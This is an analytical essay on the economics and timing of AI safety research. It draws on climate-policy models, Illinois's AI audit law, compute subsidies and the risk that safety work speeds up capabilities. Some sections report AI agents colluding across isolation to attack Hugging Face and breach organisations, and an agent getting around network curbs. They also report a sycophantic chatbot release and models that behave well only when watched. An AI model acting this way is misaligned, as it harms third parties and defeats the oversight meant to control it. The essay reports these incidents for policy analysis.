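After publishing the essay, Ord added an argument for early research that he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. Each additional person working on AI safety makes more difference if powerful AI comes soon than if it comes late, because fewer others will have had time to help.

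Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared research aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with research aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One more unit of work is then worth an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total. This gives

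value of work on early AI / value of work on late AI = P × N × R

P is the probability that AI comes early divided by the probability that it comes late. N measures how much better people can judge what will be useful if AI comes early. R is the total work people will have done if AI comes late, divided by the total if it comes early.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for P, 1.5 for N and 10 for R, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely.

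A second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase today persists as the field grows. In that model, work on late AI was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. Estimates of R ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 would have reversed the first model's result.

His early period ends in 2035. People who postpone research lose the chance to help if AI arrives in the first few years, which is when he expected additional work to matter most. Money saved for later can also be lost. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how funders should spread their spending and concludes that they should probably spend more now. It names the FTX Foundation as one of the organisations with a crucial role. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt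 in November 2022.

### How much better must later research be?

In a simple example that combines these considerations, a funder can spend money on research today and get 1 unit of safety knowledge, or spend the same amount in two years and get g units. Knowledge loses a share d of its value each year. A dangerous system will arrive at the end of one of the next N years, all equally likely, and only knowledge that exists beforehand will help. If the system arrives in the first two years, research funded in two years will not help.

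Write x for 1 − d, the share of knowledge that survives each year. The expected values are

research now: (x + x² + … + x^N) / N

research in two years: g × (x + x² + … + x^(N−2)) / N

Waiting wins if g is larger than the first sum divided by the second. If knowledge never loses value, that comes to N / (N − 2). The table shows how large g must be:

| System arrives within | No loss of knowledge | 10% lost each year | 30% lost each year |
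|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.49 |
| 10 years | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| 20 years | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Over ten years or more, the improvement needed for waiting to be better is small. Ord guessed that later research might be worth ten times as much. Spread over the 25 to 35 years he expected to have, that is a gain of 14 to 20 per cent every two years, which is enough to make waiting better over 20 years but far too little over four. In Gan's model, research productivity would have to nearly double every year for waiting to be better.

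Early research is valuable in this example because the date is uncertain. If everyone knew that the system would arrive in, say, five years, waiting two years would be better whenever g exceeded (1 − d)². With 30 per cent lost each year, waiting would be better even if later research were only half as productive.

However, obsolescence does not always favour waiting. Suppose that in any year before the system arrives, it has the same chance p of arriving. If it has not arrived in two years, the outlook will be the same as it is today, so a unit of fresh knowledge will be worth as much then as now. The loss rate therefore cancels out, and waiting is better if g exceeds 1 / (1 − p)². This threshold is about 1.23 if p is 10 per cent and 2.04 if p is 30 per cent.

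Cotton-Barratt's argument raises the g needed to justify waiting two years. If a unit of knowledge is worth three times as much when the system arrives in the first two years, the required g for ten years with no loss rises from 1.25 to 1.75. Slow research also raises the required g. A project that takes five years and is useless until finished needs a g of 1.67, because it could help for five years if it starts now but only three if it starts later. If the project takes eight years, no g is high enough, because a team that starts in two years finishes too late.

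For fixing failures that people can already measure, g could be well above all these figures, because an hour of an agent's work costs less than 3 per cent as much as an hour of a researcher's. For open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that AI does not yet raise g much beyond what it saves on engineering, although two years of progress could change that.

Besides funding research now or waiting, the funder can pay to make later research more productive. The agents in Anthropic's experiment, for example, needed tests that people had already written. Suppose ten teams will be at work in two years, each producing g units of research, and today's money could pay for tests that make every team 15 per cent more productive. The tests would add 1.5g units, while saving the money to hire an eleventh team would add only g. The tests are therefore the better choice however productive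 later research becomes, provided they still suit the systems of the time and at least seven teams use them.

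## Can requiring safety now bring its cost down?

Requiring safety can bring its cost down if the requirement gives AI companies a lasting reason to want cheaper safeguards. Paying for research is not enough if companies would lose money by using the results. A carbon price gives companies a reason to use clean technology. AI has no equivalent. The nearest substitute is a rule that holds back a system until its safeguards are ready. So far, companies have mostly set such rules themselves and can change them.

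### Taxes and subsidies in Popp's model

A carbon tax and a research subsidy correct different market failures. The tax makes polluters pay for climate damage, while the subsidy compensates inventors for the benefits that go to their competitors. *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (Popp, 2006) cites estimates that research returns 30 to 50 per cent to society, compared with private returns on investment of 7 to 15 per cent.

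Popp compared the two policies in ENTICE-BR, using his middle starting price for carbon-free energy, $1,200:

| Policy | Gain over no policy, in trillions of 1990 dollars | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax and research subsidies | 2.43 | 100% |
| Carbon tax alone | 2.31 | 95% |
| Subsidies alone, set with the climate benefit in mind | 0.27 | 11% |
| Subsidies alone, ignoring the climate benefit | 0.23 | 9% |

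By 2105 the subsidies raise spending on carbon-free energy research by 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the tax. But the subsidies hardly change emissions, because companies still have little reason to use the inventions.

The ranking depends on how much other research the subsidies displace. When Popp assumed they displaced none, subsidies alone produced a larger gain than the tax alone. Subsidies also did much better, with a gain of $2.18 trillion, when he doubled the gap between what energy research is worth to society and what it earns for firms.

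Popp also tried requiring at least 10 per cent of energy to come from the carbon-free source, in addition to a carbon tax. The gain was $1.57 trillion, less than with the best tax alone. The requirement only made clean energy reach 10 per cent sooner, and had no effect after that. However, the model leaves out learning by doing, so the estimated gain excludes any benefit from what producers might learn from the early installations.

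If AI works in the same way, research funding alone will be enough to get companies to adopt safeguards that become almost free. For example, a company may adopt a filter that adds 1 per cent to its running costs even if no rule requires it. But a safeguard that makes a product noticeably slower or weaker needs some other source of demand, at least until research reduces those drawbacks.

### Customers and liability

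Customers create some of that demand. For example, a travel agency will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't give its clients false legal advice. Tsoy uses this example to introduce an economic model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms pay for accidents, and the supplier benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates with them.

The supplier may invest too little, because it receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. Suppose it charges a subscription and keeps half the benefit, and that quadrupling its safety data only doubles the data's usefulness for the firms' own tasks. By Tsoy's formulas, it then collects a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's profit. If the firms also do their own safety training, they make up the difference, so their products are just as safe, but the industry spends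 more on safety.

This also limits what a government can achieve by regulating the supplier. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety. The supplier provides 40 and the firm adds 60. If an audit makes the supplier provide 70, each firm cuts its own contribution to 30 and the total stays at 100. The industry may save money, but its products become safer only if the supplier has to provide more than 100.

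Competition between the firms encourages investment in safety, because a firm with a safer product can win customers from its rivals. Tsoy finds that firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit.

Making the supplier liable for accidents does not always increase safety. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the supplier, the supplier passes the cost back through higher fees and safety stays the same. Adding new liability on top of the existing liability increases safety spending if that spending can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly reduces everyone's profits, which can lower safety spending.

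Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk, where customers and courts are likely to be much less effective. Bad legal advice hurts the travel agency's own clients, but the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would mostly be strangers to both the company and its customers. A company also can't pay more than it owns. One worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so even perfect courts would give it too little reason to prevent the disaster.

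### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Legislators can create demand for safety where customers do not. On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their internal controls and their compliance with the Act, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

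Much of the audit concerns the developer's own plan. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that each developer must publish a framework that defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk and the safeguards it will apply. The developer must review both before releasing a model or making significant use of it internally. The Act requires the developer to follow this framework but sets no minimum level of safety for all models, so a company could make its audit easier by promising less.

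The requirement could still encourage innovation, because developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's best practices. If one company shows that a better safeguard costs little, its rivals will find it harder to justify leaving it out. But there is not yet much of a standard to work from. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work.

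The fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of the revenue at which the main duties begin. Publicity may matter more, since the developer has to publish a redacted version of the audit report. Cooley also warns companies that the audit's findings could become evidence in lawsuits.

Developers have about 18 months between the signing of the Act and the start of the audits. In Goulder and Schneider's simulation of an announced carbon tax, companies started research before the tax began, which made the policy cheaper. Illinois has announced a date but not how safe models must be by then, so developers have less reason to invest in any particular safeguard. Still, on the day the bill passed the Illinois House, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of Illinois, California and New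 York, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

The Act may do more to reduce the cost of checking safety than the cost of achieving it. Mondaq cites projections that the number of models above the computing threshold will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That growth would give auditors many more chances to find cheaper ways of testing developers' claims. The market also extends beyond one state. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York together account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

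### Holding a model back until it is safe

A company can also decide not to release a model until its safeguards meet a fixed standard. If each day of delay costs the company $20 million, research that lets it release the model two weeks earlier is worth $280 million, far more than the largest fine in Illinois. The company also has a reason to look for the cheapest safeguard that meets the standard, which is how a requirement would lower the alignment tax.

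In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, and OpenAI now has a commercial reason to solve that problem.

The incentive is weaker if a company can lower its own standard. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Similarly, a power company that could stop paying a carbon tax whenever a rival caught up would have less reason to invest in clean technology. A pass-or-fail standard also gives a company no reason to exceed it. American sulphur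 rules before 1990, for example, led inventors to make scrubbers cheaper but no better at removing sulphur.

### Changing the price of compute

A government might instead tax or subsidize computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied this in a model of developers who compete to build a powerful AI system. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety:

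performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 10 per cent risk. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. The exponent θ is the alignment tax, which Jensen and his colleagues call the safety tax. The higher θ is, the more a gain in performance reduces safety.

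If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the risk starts at 10 per cent, doubling compute lowers the risk to about 8.5 per cent when θ is 0.5, but raises it to about 11.7 per cent when θ is 1.5. More expensive compute therefore makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

A tax on compute is a poor substitute for a carbon tax because it also makes safety research more expensive. A moderate subsidy for one developer can also be counterproductive, because a rival may spend less on safety in order to keep up. This can happen even when the subsidy goes to the developer that expects a disaster to do more harm. A very large subsidy can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety.

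Jensen and colleagues calculated what developers would do under many combinations of assumptions and checked that the same patterns appeared, but they did not prove these results. The model also fixes A and θ, the two quantities that safety research is meant to improve, so it cannot show whether a policy lowers the alignment tax over time. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying compute discounts for developers that commit to a given level of safety. Such a discount would create demand for safety as well as subsidizing compute.

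### Learning from released systems

OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, or releasing increasingly capable systems in stages and using experience with each to make the next safer. This is the AI industry's main argument for learning by doing. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how OpenAI prepared for risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3, then found other misuse that it had considered less important, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

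In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. The company later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not tested specifically for this problem before release, and promised to do so in future. OpenAI learned something useful from the failure because it was easy to see and reverse, and later models could fail in the same way.

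Companies learn much less from practice when failures are hard to see, impossible to recover from or unlike later ones. Suppose a company watches 50,000 conversations before releasing a model more widely. If a dangerous response occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the company should see about five. If it occurs once in 10 million, the company has a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing one. A staged release therefore reveals common problems first, but a single rare one might cause a catastrophe. If a model behaves well because it can tell that people are watching, even a very large trial may reveal no problems.

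The people who bear the risk often don't gain from what is learned. A solar panel factory bears most of the losses from its own mistakes, but when an AI company learns from the misuse of its product, the victims may never have used the product or agreed to the risk.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

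The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack happened while OpenAI was testing the agents, so a more gradual public release would not have prevented it, and Hugging Face bore the risk of the test.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. It then stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

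These changes did not prevent a related failure. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a much wider pause, which the Associated Press linked to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The September failure appears to have been much less harmful than the July attack, but two incidents are too few to show whether OpenAI's controls are improving faster than its agents' ability to get around them.

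Even if the Illinois law had been in force, it might not have made the July attack visible any sooner. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that developers will have to report certain cases in which a model, outside a controlled test, deceives its developer to escape control. The July attack began inside an evaluation, so lawyers could disagree about whether that duty applied. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so it doesn't help if nobody notices one. Regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which the Act also requires, are more likely to reveal such problems.

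### Promises of compute and time

Some commitments set aside resources specifically for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. The team responsible never received that much, according to Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), which cited people familiar with the matter. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike complained publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed.

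The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the amount of compute promised did not grow with the company. If OpenAI had used a fifth of its 2023 compute for alignment every year while its total compute doubled yearly, alignment's share would have fallen from 20 per cent in the first year to 2.5 per cent in the fourth.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a minimum share of compute for safety, like the one in Gan's simulations. This would avoid the problem, because the amount of compute for safety would rise with the total. Auditors can also measure a share of compute more easily than the safety of a model. But a company could meet the requirement by relabelling work that makes its products more useful, and it would not have to adopt what the researchers found. Like Popp's research subsidies, a minimum share might produce knowledge without creating demand for it.

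An Illinois Act could make a voluntary promise of this kind harder to break. If a developer wrote a minimum safety share into its published framework, it would have to meet that minimum, and an auditor would check its compliance every year from 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that, from January 2027, the Act prohibits material misrepresentations about compliance with the framework. A developer could still change its framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

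The amount of safety research Amodei's proposed slowdown would produce depends on how companies use the extra time. If total compute stays constant, a six-month delay with 5 per cent of compute going to safety adds as much safety compute as raising the share from 5 to 20 per cent for two months. The delay is more useful for research that must be done in stages, while the larger share brings results sooner.

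Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the steps Amodei proposed, giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither promise sets aside any compute for safety research. OpenAI's September pause creates a more direct incentive to develop safeguards, because the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional ones, and each day of waiting costs it money. But OpenAI decides when the safeguards are good enough, unless it gives the outside evaluators a say.

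## Does early safety work displace other work or speed up capabilities?

Early safety work can both displace other work and speed up capabilities, and the two effects partly offset each other. It delays dangerous systems if it takes compute or people from capability research, but brings them sooner if its results make AI systems more capable (capability spillover). Climate economists have long studied displacement, but their standard models have no close equivalent of capability spillover.

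### What safety research displaces

In Popp's ENTICE model, each dollar of energy research displaces 50 cents of other research. For AI, the importance of a similar effect depends on what safety research displaces. Moving chips from capability research to safety research slows the work that creates the danger, much as moving scientists out of dirty technology helps the transition to clean technology in Acemoglu's model. Moving chips away from customers gives them less service but does not delay dangerous systems. If a cancer biologist takes up AI safety, cancer research loses a researcher.

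Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on compute. About 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, so the true safety share may be higher. But Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same compute as going to "safety monitoring", which may add less to knowledge than research does. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

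Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute is smaller than its 6 per cent share of research compute. Gan calculates from the company's registration statement, a financial document for investors, that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 per cent or more covered research, internal use and free users. If research had made up 73 per cent of the total, safety's share of the total would have been about 4.4 per cent, close to the 5 per cent in Gan's full-speed scenario.

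At that size, safety research displaces little other work. If Anthropic doubled safety's share of research compute from 6 to 12 per cent, capability research's share would fall from 94 to 88 per cent. In Gan's model, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, so capability research would slow by about 3 per cent, and an 18-month takeoff period would last about 11 days longer.

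A larger increase raises the question of whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. Gan compares how much taking compute from each reduces hazard per unit of service that customers lose. In the main case, where customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually releases, taking it from customers does better on this measure. But taking it from capability research does better if that research already uses more than 64 per cent of compute, because a given cut then delays progress less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 per cent in early 2026. Capability research's share may therefore have passed 64 per cent within a year, but it may not have, because these figures include free users.

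Compute shares do not show where researchers come from. A student who joins a safety team slows capability research slightly if they would otherwise have joined a capability team, but not if they would have become a physicist. Some safety researchers also move into capability research. Dario Amodei worked on human feedback as a safety researcher at OpenAI, then helped lead the development of GPT-3 before co-founding Anthropic. Some of the money spent training safety researchers may therefore help capability research.

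The supply of trained people may matter less as AI does more of the work. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Agents run on chips, so safety and capability teams that rely on agents compete mainly for compute.

### Why clean energy research is different

In Goulder and Mathai's model and in Popp's, clean research does not itself add carbon to the air or bring warming forward. Popp's planner chooses to burn slightly more fossil fuel when better alternatives are on the way, but the research does not force this increase. Acemoglu and his colleagues' model comes closest to showing a spillover, since better clean technology increases dirty production if clean and dirty inputs are poor substitutes.

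In AI the connection is more direct. A method that gets a model to do what people ask makes it safer, but also better at any task people give it, including writing the software that trains its successor.

Faster progress then leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies develop AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. This may already be happening. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That finding does not show that safety research caused the acceleration. But Anthropic kept the details of what was driving it out of METR's report, partly because they might help other companies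 go faster. Safety researchers face the same choice about what to share whenever their results would also help rivals build more capable systems.

### The dispute over human feedback

Training on human feedback is the best-known case of possible spillover. Safety researchers helped develop it, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. Critics say that it intensified the race between companies by making chatbots commercially viable. A model trained only to continue text often ignores requests, and few people would pay for it. Training on human feedback made models better at following instructions, and OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The success of products trained this way attracted investors and rivals.

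Defenders answer that the advance was coming anyway. Any company that sells a language model wants it to follow instructions, and could have made much of the same progress by training it on examples of good answers. Christiano, who helped develop the method, adds that leaving easy improvements unused creates a gap between what AI could do and what it does. When somebody closes the gap, AI improves more suddenly than it otherwise would have. This argument is strong only if somebody was almost certain to close the gap, and if closing it early does not attract investment that speeds up later progress.

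If the advance was coming anyway, however, its safety benefits were coming too. Suppose another company would have developed training with human feedback a year later. The actual inventors then brought forward both safer models and better products by one year, and they can't take full credit for the safety while denying responsibility for speeding up the products.

Defenders therefore also need their other argument, that human feedback displaced less safe methods. Without human feedback, a company might have trained its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible, or to raise an automatic score that nobody checked. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what companies would have done.

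The amount of time lost depends on whether human feedback raised capability once or made it grow faster. If compute doubles every six months, a method worth 10 per cent more compute brings later milestones forward by

6 × log2(1.1) = 0.83 months

or about 25 days. Some critics say that such a gain compounds, but under steady exponential growth a 10 per cent lead remains a 10 per cent lead, and every later milestone comes the same 25 days earlier. Investment is different. If a successful product attracts enough money to shorten the doubling time from six months to five, a milestone that was 60 months away arrives in 50. The critics' case is therefore strongest where it concerns investment. OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT contributed to that as well as the research did.

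### Do safety tests measure safety?

Researchers cannot easily tell safety gains from capability gains if their safety tests reward both. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far common safety tests do this. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe.

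| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
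| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The first four safety tests therefore ranked models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress on safety.

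How closely calibration correlates with accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure it. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. One common measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent with accuracy. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent because it also rewards a model for being right more often. The Brier score can still help compare two methods on the same model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

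These correlations show that scores on some safety tests would rise as companies built larger models, even without safety research. They do not show that safety research makes AI more capable. Much of the improvement may be what the climate debate calls autonomous, and counting it all as a result of safety research would exaggerate the case for starting early. Sycophancy, however, was worse in the more capable models, so ordinary progress was not solving that problem.

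Ren and colleagues recommend defining safety research by goals that researchers can measure separately from general capability. This would make spillover easier to detect, but it might exclude work that safety needs. For example, people may be unable to supervise a very capable system without help from another capable system.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports similar problems in tests of AI agents, and lists correlations with capability among its firmest findings. It also shows that a program can do well on R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of agents' behaviour are safe, by always answering "unsafe". The usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe cases that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

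*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, is more encouraging. It finds that safety and capability only partly improve together. Training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would have. Some safety work can therefore achieve what capability research would not, even if many tests don't distinguish safety from capability.

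### How much lost time cancels the gain?

Consider a project that reduces the hazard from a future system by a fraction f but brings the system forward by L months. Other safety research would have continued during those months. If that research halves the hazard every T months, then

hazard with the project / hazard without it = (1 − f) × 2^(L / T)

The project breaks even when this ratio is 1, which gives

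L = T × log2(1 / (1 − f))

The table gives the break-even loss of time in months:

| Reduction in hazard from the project | Other research halves hazard every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |

In Gan's scenario, the hazard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project that lowers the hazard by 10 per cent reduces it overall only if it brings the system forward by less than 1.2 months. If it brings the system forward by four months, the hazard ends up 27 per cent higher than it would have been without the project. For a project that lowers the hazard by 1 per cent, the limit is about three and a half days.

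The same formula gives the safety benefit needed to justify a known spillover. If a safety method advances capabilities as much as a 10 per cent increase in compute, about 25 days are lost in the earlier example, so the method has to lower the hazard by at least 6.9 per cent to be justified.

Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying that it advances safety more than capability. This justifies the project only if it adds more safety progress than everyone else would have made in the time lost to faster capability progress. The more productive other safety researchers are, the harder this condition is to meet.

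The formula assumes that all safety research is interchangeable, so it may overrate projects with spillover. If some research has to proceed in stages, as in Soares's example, a project could finish all the work that can be divided among people and still do harm by leaving too little time for the rest. The lost months may also be unusually valuable because they come just before the dangerous system arrives, when researchers would have had the best tools and the most similar systems to study. If other research would by then have halved the hazard every four months instead of every eight, the break-even loss would be half as large.

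Lost time matters less for two other reasons. Better AI speeds up safety research, so if safety knowledge grew only with capability, faster progress would leave us with just as much of it at each level of capability. Faster progress also shortens our exposure to the systems already in use.

### Spillover in Gan's model

Gan also considers a regulator who has to fix the shares of compute before finding out how safety research works. In three of the 13 possibilities, extra safety compute also advances capability, with each unit counting as 0.2 units of capability research. The regulator chooses the shares that minimize its largest possible regret. Regret is the amount by which the risk of catastrophe exceeds the lowest risk it could have achieved with full information.

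In the main case, where customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually releases, the regulator puts 50 per cent of compute into capability research and 14.5 per cent into safety. Subtracting the regret from the resulting risk gives the last column:

| How safety research turns out | Risk with the fixed shares | Lowest risk with full information |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | 58.1% | 58.1% |
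| Same, with spillover | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Safety learning grows with total compute, with spillover | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Weak research that applies only partly to later systems, with spillover | 98.1% | 97.8% |

Spillover alone raises the risk by only 0.6 percentage points. Under Gan's formulas, the extra safety compute speeds up capability research by about 1.8 per cent, so the takeoff period ends about six days earlier. The safety work also reduces the total hazard by more than a third. By the break-even calculation, that reduction would roughly offset the loss of five months.

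The larger regret of 5.4 points, the gap between the two columns, comes from taking less compute for safety than the limit on lost service allows. With spillover, customers get better models sooner and lose less service overall, so a regulator who knew about it could take more of their compute. In the worst of the 13 cases, the regret is 5.9 points. Knowing in advance whether there is spillover would eliminate that regret, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. The regulator in this model should therefore find out how much of the safety research also advances capability before trying to measure how productive that research is.

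The model probably makes spillover look less harmful than it would be in practice. The 0.2 figure is an assumption, and the modeled danger ends with the takeoff period, so finishing that period early has an advantage. The model also includes only one company. In practice, a published method could help every rival, and a successful product could draw more investment into the whole industry, as critics say happened with human feedback.

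### Why a negative alignment tax is also a warning

AE Studio welcomes a negative alignment tax because it gives companies their own reasons to adopt safer methods. But a tax of −5 points means that safety training raised the model's ability score by 5 points. The same result that suggests companies are likely to adopt a method is therefore also evidence that safety work advances capabilities.

Some gains in ability hasten danger more than others. A chatbot that wrongly refuses fewer requests is more pleasant to use but does little to help anyone train its successor. Four of AE Studio's ten examples improve mathematical reasoning or planning, which could help with AI research itself. By contrast, Anthropic's filter adds about 1 per cent to running costs and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. If companies are willing to pay that much, such a method may be preferable to one that also makes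 models more capable.

A safeguard can expose the public to danger sooner even if it adds no ability, because companies release systems sooner once they think them safe enough. For example, a company that refuses to release anything with more than a 5 per cent chance of disaster would hold back a system at 8 per cent. If research lowers the chance to 4 per cent, the company releases the system, and the public faces a risk it would otherwise have avoided for the time being. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits, so research that solves this problem will probably also lead to an earlier release. The research makes people safer only if it removes the danger, and not just the failures that OpenAI's tests can detect.
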